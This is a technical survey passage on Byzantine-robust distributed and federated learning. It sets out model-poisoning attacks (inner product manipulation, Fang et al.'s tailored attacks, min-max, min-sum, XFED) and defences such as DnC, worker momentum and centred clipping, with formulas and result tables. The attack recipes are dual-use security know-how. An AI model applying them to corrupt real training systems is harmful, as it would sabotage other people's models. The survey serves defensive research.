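The median probably passed the 2018 test because a smaller share of the workers was hostile and the task, classifying MNIST digits, was easier. With normal noise, six attackers out of 20 can move the median by about 0.56σ, a third of the shift that 12 out of 25 can cause. Scaling doesn't explain the result, since the median resists large vectors no better than small ones.

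*Fall of Empires* offers another explanation for the results of Yin and colleagues' tests with mislabelled digits. Wrong labels probably produce gradients that fall on both sides of the honest ones in each coordinate, so they largely cancel, whereas an effective attack puts every hostile value on the same side. This is plausible, but those tests also had very few hostile workers, two out of 40 and one out of ten. Even perfectly placed values would have moved the median by only about 0.07σ and 0.14σ, respectively.

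### A revised definition of tolerance

Xie and colleagues claimed that a limit on distance is not enough to protect SGD, but they did not argue that the earlier theorems were wrong. Yin and colleagues' theorem for non-convex losses illustrates the difference. If the median's error is at most Δ, training reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most √2Δ. An attacker can reverse the update only where the gradient is shorter than Δ, and the theorem guarantees no further progress there.

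They proposed that an aggregation rule should count as Byzantine-tolerant only if

$$\langle g, \, \mathbb{E}F \rangle \ge 0$$

whatever the Byzantine workers send. This is less new than it looks. The (α, f)-resilience of Blanchard and colleagues already required a positive inner product and specified how large it must be. The difference is that Krum has that property only when the gradient is long compared with the noise, whereas the revised definition makes no such exception.

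Dropping the exception creates two problems. A server that ignores its workers and always outputs zero satisfies the definition, although the model never learns. A useful rule, meanwhile, may not be able to satisfy it. In the lower-bound example of Yin and colleagues, the server receives the same distribution of values whether the true slope is 0.14σ or −0.14σ. The definition requires the average output to be at least zero in one case and at most zero in the other, so it must be exactly zero. Some assumption about noise is unavoidable if the server has only one round's vectors. The definition is more useful as a test for a given attack than as a property to prove for all attacks.

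### How much depends on having nearly half the workers

Few real systems would have 12 hostile workers out of 25, and both theorems are about the largest f that the rules allow. The attack still works with fewer attackers, but its strength falls at different rates for the two rules. The table gives the gradient length, as a multiple of √d·σ, below which the attackers can reverse the update. It assumes independent normal noise and a true gradient spread evenly over the coordinates. The attackers send very large vectors against the median and use ε = 0.1 against Krum.

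| Byzantine workers out of 25 | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.67 | not allowed |
| 11 | 1.21 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The objection is reasonable for the median. Five attackers can reverse the update only when the gradient is less than a third as long as one worker's noise, and a single attacker can do so only when further training would barely improve the model. The experiment with 12 attackers is therefore weak evidence about a system in which one worker in 20 is hostile.

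The number of attackers matters much less for Krum. Once the gradient is a little shorter than the noise, Krum can select a lone attacker's vector because, like those of Baruch's attackers, it contains very little noise. Extra attackers only make this possible earlier in training. The worst-case error bound also changes gradually with the number of attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared error of a slightly adapted Krum at 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the variance among the honest vectors, which is 28 times for 11 Byzantine workers out of 25 and still 8 times for five.

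The attackers also need to know the average of the honest workers' gradients. In the experiments they were omniscient and knew it exactly, but hostile workers with their own data can estimate it. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* defines the attack using such an estimate.

Researchers still use inner product manipulation as a test. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) lists it alongside reversed updates, wrong labels and the attack of Baruch and colleagues, and sets its strength with a constant. A fixed ε can make a defence look better than it is, as Krum's success against ε = 10 showed. The experiments in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) avoid this by searching for the most effective scale.

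## 2020 and 2021: Attacks computed against a known aggregation rule

Both 2019 attacks used a formula that determined the malicious vector except for one constant. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), the attacker instead computes a new vector each round. The attacker runs the server's aggregation rule on its own machine, tries different vectors and sends the most damaging ones that the rule accepts, so the attack changes with the rule.

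### The optimisation problem

As in the work of Baruch and colleagues, workers send updated models instead of gradients. Let $\theta_t$ be the current model and $\theta_{t+1}$ the next one if nobody attacks. For each parameter j, let $q_j$ be 1 if honest training would raise it and −1 if honest training would lower it. The attackers want the server to produce a model $\theta'_{t+1}$ that maximises

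$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} q_j \,\big(\theta_{t+1,j} - \theta'_{t+1,j}\big).$$

Suppose honest training would raise one parameter by 0.1 and lower another by 0.3, and the attack turns these changes into −0.05 and −0.2. Reversing the first change adds 0.15 to the sum and shrinking the second adds 0.10, for a total of 0.25, so attackers gain from every parameter whose change they shrink or reverse.

Fang and colleagues also tried an objective that rewards any large change, regardless of direction. With logistic regression on MNIST, this raised Krum's error rate to 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the directed attack. But the trimmed mean's error was 0.10 and the median's was 0.12, no worse than without an attack, whereas the directed attack raised them to 0.52 and 0.29. These two rules allow only small shifts per round, which probably cancel out unless they consistently oppose the gradient.

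### The solution for Krum

The attackers need Krum to select a hostile vector. Fang and colleagues restrict that vector to the form

$$\theta' = \theta_t - \lambda q,$$

which moves every parameter by λ in the wrong direction. The other f − 1 attackers send nearly identical vectors to support it. Only λ remains to be found, and the attackers want the largest value at which Krum still selects θ′.

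Krum's scores limit λ. Each score adds up squared distances to n − f − 2 neighbours, and θ′ has f − 1 near-copies, so n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours must be honest. It lies √d·λ from $\theta_t$. If every honest model is within a distance D of $\theta_t$, then θ′ is at least √d·λ − D from each of them. Let S be the lowest score of any honest model when only honest neighbours count. Krum can select θ′ only if (n − 2f − 1)(√d·λ − D)² is at most S, which gives

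$$\lambda \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S}{(n-2f-1)\,d}} + \frac{D}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

The attackers start at this limit and halve λ until Krum selects their vector.

This search can stop well below the largest value Krum would accept. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are hostile, and the honest models differ only by independent noise with standard deviation σ per parameter, much larger than their common step. The limit is then about 2.6σ, and Krum would accept values up to about 1.28σ. The first halving gives 1.3σ, which Krum narrowly rejects, and the second gives 0.66σ, about half of what the attackers could have used.

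All this assumes that the attackers see the honest models. If they see only their own workers' models, they estimate the direction q from the average of the f models those workers would have sent if honest. They then look for a λ at which Krum, applied to those f models and θ′, selects θ′. If no λ works, they add copies of θ′ until one does.

### The solution for the trimmed mean and the median

Attackers don't have to search for the best value to send against the trimmed mean. Lowering one worker's value can never raise the output, so if honest training would raise a parameter, the attackers do best by sending a value below every honest one. It doesn't matter how far below, as in the seven-worker example from 2018.

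Fang and colleagues use the same attack on the median. They choose values just beyond the honest workers' extremes, so that an additional outlier check is less likely to catch them. With 20 hostile workers out of 100 and normal noise, the trimmed mean moves by about 0.42σ and the median by about 0.32σ.

Attackers who cannot see the honest values estimate each parameter's mean and standard deviation from their own workers. They then send values three to four standard deviations from the mean, opposite to the direction the parameter would move without an attack. For 80 honest workers with normal noise, these values lie beyond all the honest ones with a probability of at least 0.898. The attackers must also guess the direction, and they did so correctly for 76% of the parameters in an MNIST network trained with the trimmed mean.

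### Results and transfer between rules

The experiments had 100 workers, 20 of them hostile, and each worker took one SGD step per round. The server knew f. Fang and colleagues made the data heterogeneous by dividing the workers into as many groups as there were classes and sending half of each class's examples to one group. CH-MNIST consists of 5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. The table gives error rates for neural networks:

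| Data set | Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Attack, own workers' data only | Attack, all honest models known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| | Median | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| | Median | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
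| CH-MNIST | Krum | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | Median | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Krum's error on MNIST rose from 0.11 to 0.75 even though the attackers saw none of the honest models, and full knowledge raised it by only another 0.02. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, Krum did no better than guessing under attack. The attack on Krum also raised Bulyan's error with logistic regression on MNIST from 0.14 to 0.36. It used 20 hostile workers out of 100, and Bulyan's guarantee allows up to 24.

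Part of the damage to the median was temporary. When the server kept the best model from any round instead of the last one, the median's error on MNIST under the attack without honest models was 0.11 instead of 0.28. Krum's error was still 0.69.

Attackers who don't know the rule have to guess. Fang and colleagues tested what happens if they guess wrong, again using only their own workers' data and logistic regression on MNIST:

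| Attack designed for | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The attack on the trimmed mean fails against Krum. It places every coordinate of a hostile vector 3σ to 4σ from the honest mean, so the vector's squared distance from an honest one is about 13dσ², compared with 2dσ² between honest vectors, and Krum rejects it. Vectors designed to attack Krum must stay closer to the honest ones, so the other rules also fail to exclude them, but they move the result less.

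### What the hidden constants explain

Fang and colleagues argued that the guarantee for the trimmed mean ignores constant factors, so an attack can multiply a model's error without violating the guarantee.

This is correct, but constants are only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues' bound has a Byzantine term of order (f/n)σ per coordinate, which is 0.2σ here. The best attack achieves about 0.42σ, so the constant is only about 2. The rate also does not determine how many images a model misclassifies when all its parameters are slightly wrong.

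The theorem also assumes that all workers draw from one distribution, and the experiments violated that assumption. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, later ran the same attack on MNIST with homogeneous data, where it lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but heterogeneity probably accounts for much of the damage Fang and colleagues measured.

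### Testing updates on validation data

Fang and colleagues then tried to detect hostile models by their effect. Their server holds a small validation set, 100 examples in the experiments. For each received model, it runs the aggregation rule once with that model and once without it, and compares the two results on the validation set. It removes the f models that do the most harm and aggregates the rest with the same rule. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) measures harm by the error rate, and Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) by the loss. For logistic regression on MNIST without an attack, the error rate was 0.14 with Krum and 0.12 with the trimmed mean, whichever check the server used. Under attack, the error rates were:

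| Server's rule | Attack designed for | No check | ERR | LFR | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

LFR fully protected the trimmed mean from the attack designed for that rule. It helped Krum much less, probably because the hostile models are near-copies of one another. If the server leaves one out, Krum selects another and the result hardly changes, so no single model appears harmful. In some cases LFR made the result worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest models.

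Shejwalkar and Houmansadr exploited the same weakness with enormous vectors. The trimmed mean discards these vectors whether or not the server leaves another one out, so hostile and honest vectors receive nearly equal scores and some hostile ones pass the check. On MNIST, the attack reduced the accuracy of the trimmed mean with both checks from 96.1% to 11.9%. Without the checks, the trimmed mean lost at most 11.6 points to any attack in that comparison. But the collapse seems to occur only if the server averages the remaining vectors. Fang and colleagues instead applied the trimmed mean to them again, which would have removed the enormous values.

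### Min-max and min-sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr thought that Fang and colleagues had left much of the possible damage undone. In their own attack, all the hostile workers send

$$u = \bar g_H + \gamma p ,$$

where $\bar g_H$ is the average of the honest gradients and p is a fixed direction. They considered three directions: the honest average reversed and scaled to length 1, the reversed signs of its coordinates, and the negative of the standard deviation in each coordinate. The attacker searches for the best γ, raising it after each success and lowering it after each failure, in ever smaller steps. It therefore gets close to the largest acceptable value, whereas the halving search can stop at half of it.

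An attacker who knows the aggregation rule tests each γ by running the rule. A value succeeds against Krum if Krum selects a hostile vector, and against Multi-Krum or Bulyan if all f hostile vectors enter the selection set. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker looks for the γ that moves the output farthest from the average of the honest vectors.

If the rule is unknown, the attacker uses the honest gradients as a guide to what any rule would accept. The min-max attack takes the largest γ for which

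$$\max_i \|u - g_i\| \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \|g_i - g_j\| ,$$

so the hostile vector is no farther from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. The min-sum attack replaces this with

$$\sum_i \|u - g_i\|^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \|g_i - g_j\|^2 .$$

Here i and j run over the honest workers. With one parameter and honest values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2, either attack can submit a value as low as 0.9, which is also the lowest honest value. With many parameters and independent noise, both attacks allow a shift of about √d·σ from the honest mean, which is about as far as an honest vector lies from it. The hostile errors add up in the average because they all point the same way, while the honest errors largely cancel.

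That shift is about one standard deviation per coordinate if it is spread evenly. For 50 workers, including ten hostile ones, the formulas of Baruch and colleagues allow a shift of only 0.25σ to 0.47σ.

### How much knowledge of the rule is worth

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks with 20% of the workers hostile. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR10, with 50 workers, homogeneous data and attackers who saw the honest gradients:

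| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang | Tailored | Baruch | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Keeping the rule secret gives little protection, since the better of the two general attacks came within about 6 points of the tailored one for every rule except Krum. Hiding the honest gradients also helped little, and the tailored attacks still lowered accuracy by 34.6 to 45.0 points, because the attackers' workers held data from the same source as the honest workers. Accuracy under Krum fell to the level of guessing when only 5% of the workers were hostile.

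The attack's effect depends heavily on the direction p. Against Krum on MNIST, the reversed average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the reversed signs lowered it by 24.1. Attackers can find the best direction by simulating training with their own workers, and the directions ranked in the same order in these simulations as in the full experiments.

*FedReview* (2024) argues that min-max and min-sum have little effect in practical federated learning, even if the server simply averages. If p is the reversed average, the hostile vector equals $(1 - \gamma/\|\bar g_H\|)\,\bar g_H$, which points backwards only if γ is larger than the length of the honest average. Workers who take many local steps send long updates, so the hostile vector may be just a shortened version of the honest average. The argument seems sound for that direction, though Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used other directions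 on MNIST and CIFAR10. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticizes these attacks for being computed one round at a time and ignoring consistency between rounds.

### The divide-and-conquer defence

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), which looks for the direction in which the received gradients vary most. If the attackers all push the same way, that should be their direction. The server does the following:

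1. It picks 10,000 coordinates at random, because the calculation is too expensive for whole gradients.
2. It subtracts the mean and finds the direction of greatest variance.
3. It scores each gradient by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and removes those with the highest scores. For homogeneous data it removes f of them.
4. It averages the remaining gradients. If the server repeats the procedure with other coordinates, it keeps only gradients that survive every time.

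By the supporting lemma, this direction separates hostile from honest gradients if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance in any single direction and ε is the hostile share. For ε = 0.2, the means must be about 5.5σ apart to meet this condition. A shift of 0.055σ in each of 10,000 coordinates is enough, and the min-max attack uses a far larger shift. However, the lemma applies to whole distributions, and a server with 50 gradients can only roughly estimate the direction.

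The attack designed to test DnC assumes that the attacker knows everything except which coordinates the server will pick. It searches for the largest γ at which DnC keeps all the hostile vectors. On CIFAR10, it reduced DnC's accuracy by 6.1 points, while the best earlier rule lost 36.8 points to the attack tailored to it. On MNIST, the losses were 1.9 points for DnC and 2.5 for the best earlier rule.

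DnC failed on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each worker holds one person's writing. Honest gradients therefore differ in many directions, and the min-sum attack cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. The attacker needed access to the honest gradients to do this, and without it no attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

In all these attacks, the hostile workers pool their data or send copies of one vector. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers attackers that never contact each other or a control server, such as phones infected with the same malware. Each one knows only its own data and the models the aggregation server has sent it.

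An XFED attacker computes an honest update and adds a reversed vector of length μ. It chooses μ from the global model's past changes between rounds, assuming that these changes eventually become about as large as the differences between honest workers. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds barely affect. The length of the resulting vector is μ.

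SignGuard and FLAME are newer defences that combine filtering with clipping, and FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes on trusted data. The following figures show how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on MNIST when 20% of the workers were hostile.

| Defence | XFED | Fang | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
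| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | – | 25.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | – | 34.1 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | – | 8.3 |

Attackers evidently don't need to communicate to do serious damage. Mouri and colleagues have weaker evidence for their other claim, that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases. Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than XFED to the trimmed mean and the median on MNIST. XFED's largest leads are over attacks that nobody had adapted to SignGuard or FLAME.

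### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed attack has the same form whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack, such as the tailored attacks, uses the defence's procedure to choose the hostile vectors. The choice of attack can change whether a defence appears robust. For example, Krum looks perfectly robust to the attack designed for the trimmed mean but fails badly against the attack designed for Krum.

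Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, examined how 50 papers had tested their defences. An extended audit by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, gives approximate figures:

| Practice | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Used simple attacks such as random noise or wrong labels | 40% |
| Used only MNIST | 30% |
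| Gave all workers similar data | 50% |
| Trained with one gradient step per round, which converges slowly | 40% |
| Tested a system with very many devices | 24% |
| Reported accuracy for individual workers | 4% |

These choices do not all favour the defence. Slow training gives attackers more rounds to do damage. An earlier study had found that the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of one step each. When Khan and colleagues used federated averaging, which needed only 50 rounds, accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Attacks did more damage on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST with very uneven data, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell from 86% to 59% under Fang's attack and to 51% under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's.

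The audit also includes an adaptive attack on FLDetector, a defence that predicts each worker's next update from its previous one and removes workers whose updates keep differing from the prediction. The attackers compute the same prediction and add an error about as large as the usual prediction error. FLDetector then missed some attackers in all but one of the configurations tested, and it missed all of them on FEMNIST. But it had also missed every attacker on FEMNIST in a non-adaptive test, so uneven data may be enough to defeat it there.

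Khan and colleagues recommend testing every defence with an attack tailored to it, as well as with the strongest existing attacks. Common practice falls short. The benchmark in *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 defences and 15 attacks, but only one of its eight attacks on model updates, Fang's, is built around a particular rule. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses wrong labels, min-max, min-sum and the attack of Baruch and colleagues with z fixed at 1.5, although a real attacker would try a smaller value if a defence rejected that one.

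Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, found that most defences had been tested against some adaptive attacker, but that papers defined "adaptive" so differently that their results were hard to compare. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoors, reports that bugs in the published code of several attacks had inflated their reported success.

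The strength of an adaptive test also depends on the attack its designers think of. On FEMNIST, the attack designed for DnC did slightly less damage than min-sum, which was not designed for DnC. A rule that survives one adaptive attack may therefore still fail against a later one. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed attacks for newer rules that use clipping and filtering. The attacks broke these rules, which had done well against the advanced attacks of the time.

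## 2021: Defences that remember earlier rounds

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all handle each round separately. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved that no rule of this kind can train every model accurately under attack, however many rounds it runs. They also showed that some of these rules fail even when every worker is honest. In their solution, each worker sends an average of its past gradients, and the server limits how far any one worker can move the result.

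### Failures with no attacker

Suppose honest gradients in one coordinate are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true gradient is 0. With an odd number of workers, the median is always 1 or −1. Krum's output is also always 1 or −1, because Krum returns one of the received vectors. The average of 1,001 such values is typically within about 0.03 of zero, but adding workers doesn't bring the median or Krum's output any closer.

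In this symmetric case the errors cancel over many rounds. They don't cancel if each value is 1 with probability 60% and −2 with probability 40%. The true gradient is then −0.2, but the median of many workers' values is almost always 1, so nearly every step goes the wrong way.

The same problem occurs with smooth distributions. Karimireddy and colleagues considered the density $3x^{-4}$ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Its median is $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26, so the median of the workers' values stays about 0.24 too low however many workers there are. Yin and colleagues had bounded this error by assuming limited skewness, but this distribution has infinite skewness. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that such heavy tails are common in deep learning, especially with language or imbalanced data.

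They also tested an imbalanced version of MNIST in which each class had half as many examples as the one before, so the two largest classes made up 75% of the data. Sixteen honest workers each computed a gradient on one image per round. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median never got past about 75% accuracy, because the models learned the two largest classes but did not learn the other eight.

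The trimmed mean and the new rule, centred clipping, had no such ceiling, but the comparison may favour them. According to the listed settings, the trimmed mean removes as many values from each end as there are attackers, so with no attackers it is the ordinary average. Centred clipping had a default radius of 100, which probably left most of these gradients unchanged.

The failures depend on small batches or unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that median-like rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian.

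### Why small shifts add up

In the earlier example with ten attackers among 51 workers, the median rises by about 0.3σ in each coordinate. Noise from the honest workers alone moves the median by about 0.2σ in a typical round, so the shift does not stand out. Over 100 rounds with learning rate γ, the shifts add up to move each parameter by 30γσ, while the noise typically moves it by only 2γσ because it changes sign from round to round.

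The damage therefore depends on the attack pointing the same way each time. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, checked this on CIFAR-10 for the attack of Baruch and colleagues. The cosine similarity between the shifts in consecutive rounds, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.94. The attackers scale their shift by the standard deviations across honest workers, which change slowly, so the direction stays similar even though the attackers did not choose it. When the researchers reversed the shift in every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

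A server can detect a small, persistent bias by averaging each worker's values over many rounds. Suppose a hostile worker always sends a value 1σ above the mean. In any one round, about 16% of honest workers send even higher values. Over 100 rounds, the honest workers' averages have a standard deviation of σ/10, so the hostile worker's average is ten standard deviations above the mean.

This example assumes that the gradient hardly changes during those 100 rounds. If it does change, the honest averages all move together, so the hostile worker still stands out. But the averages are then partly out of date.

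### The lower bound

An algorithm is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the workers' vectors are shuffled within each round, even if the shuffle differs between rounds. Any rule that uses only the current round has this property. So does a server that keeps a running average of its own past outputs, because the result still doesn't depend on which worker sent which vector.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for any permutation-invariant algorithm, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least order

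$$\frac{f}{n}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} .$$

Here σ² is the variance of an honest worker's whole gradient vector, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. The theorem applies to t rounds if f is at least 4(1 + log t).

The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server. An example has 600 workers, one parameter θ and μ = 1. In problem A, every worker is honest. Each worker has a 1/60 chance of drawing a rare example in each round, so about ten workers do. Their gradients are θ − 7.75σ, and the other workers' gradients are θ. The average gradient is about θ − 0.13σ, so the minimum is at about 0.13σ.

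Problem B has no rare examples. Every honest gradient is exactly θ and the minimum is at 0, but 60 of the workers are Byzantine. In each round, about ten of them send θ − 7.75σ, and they vary the exact number at random to match problem A.

The server receives the same collection of values in both problems unless more than 60 workers draw the rare example in one round of problem A, which practically never happens. A permutation-invariant algorithm must therefore give the same answer to both. If that answer minimises the loss in A, its loss in B is σ²/120 above the minimum, and an answer between the two minima is wrong for both problems.

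A server that records what each worker sends can easily tell problems A and B apart. After 600 rounds, every worker in problem A has sent the rare value about ten times, while in problem B, 60 workers have sent it about 100 times each and the others have never sent it.

Larger batches lower this minimum error by reducing σ², but more rounds or more workers do not. The error is also larger than the lower bound of Yin and colleagues might suggest. With normal noise, the unavoidable squared error in the gradient is of order (f/n)²σ². Karimireddy and colleagues assume only finite variance, which allows rare, very large honest gradients. Attackers can imitate these, which raises the squared error to order (f/n)σ².

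### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each honest worker i keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that to the server:

$$m_i^{(t)} = (1-\beta)\, g_i^{(t)} + \beta\, m_i^{(t-1)} .$$

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives ordinary gradients. With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, with the most weight on recent ones. The server applies its aggregation rule to these vectors and updates the model as usual. It does not need to store each worker's history, because every message already contains it. The method is no longer permutation-invariant in the gradients, since swapping two workers' gradients would change both running averages.

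If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the momentum settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the variance of a single gradient. The standard deviation falls to 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and to 0.07σ for β = 0.99. Byzantine workers need not average their own gradients, but they must now hide among honest momentum vectors that lie much closer together. At β = 0.99, a shift of 1σ is about 14 standard deviations of the momentum, so attackers must make their shift about 14 times smaller to stay as hard to detect as before.

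*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* had already reported in 2020 that momentum helps in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues added a proof of convergence.

### Centred clipping

Their aggregation rule starts from a centre v, normally the server's output from the previous round. It measures each worker's vector from this centre, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ, and averages the results:

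$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\, \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\Big) .$$

The server does this step once by default, but can repeat it from the new centre. The computation takes time of order nd, as it does for the median.

The five values from the first section were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −9.2. If the previous output was 1.0 and the radius is 0.5, the four honest values differ from that output by −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. These differences are within the radius, so the server leaves them unchanged. It cuts the hostile value's difference from −10.2 to −0.5. The average difference is then −0.06, so the new output is 0.94, compared with an honest mean of 1.05 and an ordinary average of −1.

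In one pass, f Byzantine workers can contribute at most fτ/n to the change in the centre. A smaller radius τ limits them further but clips more honest vectors, which biases the result. Let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. If the centre is already close to the honest mean, the bias from clipping is of order ρ²/τ. The two errors balance when τ is about ρ√(n/f), which gives a squared error of order (f/n)ρ². No rule can improve on this order if the only assumption about the honest vectors is that ρ² is finite.

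The theorem's constants, however, are large. When at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, it limits the squared error to 4,000(f/n)ρ², plus a term that shrinks with each pass. With exactly a tenth, the first term is 400ρ², a far worse guarantee than picking an honest worker at random would give. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. Part of their proof gives a constant of about 30 for a single pass from a centre already within about ρ of the true mean.

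Centred clipping uses the server's last output but stores nothing about individual workers, so the lower bound applies to it too. Without momentum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped significantly under Baruch and colleagues' attack, both for centred clipping and for the older rules.

### Convergence and experiments

The convergence theorem combines worker momentum with any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most c(f/n)ρ². After T rounds, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the rounds, is at most of order

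$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + c\,\frac{f}{n}\right)} ,$$

where σ² is again the variance of the whole vector. This tends to zero as T grows, whatever the batch size, and it does not need a gradient that is long compared with the noise, as Krum's theorem does. The value of 1 − β has to shrink along with the learning rate, like 1/√T, so long training runs need β very close to 1.

The constant c strongly affects how many rounds the guarantee requires. With two Byzantine workers out of 25 and c = 1, the bracket is three times as large as without an attack, so the same guarantee takes three times as many rounds. With c = 4,000, it takes about 8,000 times as many.

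Karimireddy and colleagues also proved a faster convergence rate, of order $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, for a modified form of momentum. Each worker computes its gradient at both the old and the new parameters on the same batch, and uses the difference to correct its running average of past gradients for the change in parameters.

In the experiments, 25 workers trained ResNet-20, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32. The inner product attack of Xie and colleagues used 11 Byzantine workers, while wrong labels, reversed gradients and the attack of Baruch and colleagues each used five. Momentum generally helped every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and with momentum it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

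These results are weaker evidence for clipping itself than they appear. Accuracy barely changed when the radius varied from 0.1 to 1,000, and at 1,000 the rule can hardly differ from averaging unless a worker sends an enormous vector. Baruch and colleagues had found that averaging withstood their attack better than the robust rules, so some of centred clipping's success may come from its similarity to averaging. Every attack in these tests also predated centred clipping, so none exploited how it works.

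### The same workers must stay Byzantine

All of this assumes the set of Byzantine workers never changes. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. In problem B, the hostile values would then come from all 600 workers in turn, so the workers' histories would look the same as in problem A.

An attacker could create this situation by rejoining under new names, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent it. That is easy for ten hospitals, but in a system that trains on millions of phones, a typical phone takes part once, so it has no past gradients to average. Registration also doesn't help if malware spreads from machine to machine, because the theorem counts every worker that is ever compromised, even if only two are hostile at any one time.

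### Servers that keep a record of each worker

A server can also store the histories itself. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) does this, using a bound on how far an honest worker's accumulated gradients can stray by chance over many rounds. The method has optimal guarantees, but only for convex losses. In 2021 Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended it to non-convex losses with a method called Safeguard.

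Safeguard has a theoretical advantage over momentum with centred clipping because it provably reaches a local minimum, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues guarantee only a point with a small gradient, which may be a saddle point. However, Safeguard's proof assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which rules out even normally distributed noise. Safeguard also has to remove suspected workers, either permanently, which is risky if one is honest, or until the end of a time window whose length the user has to choose.

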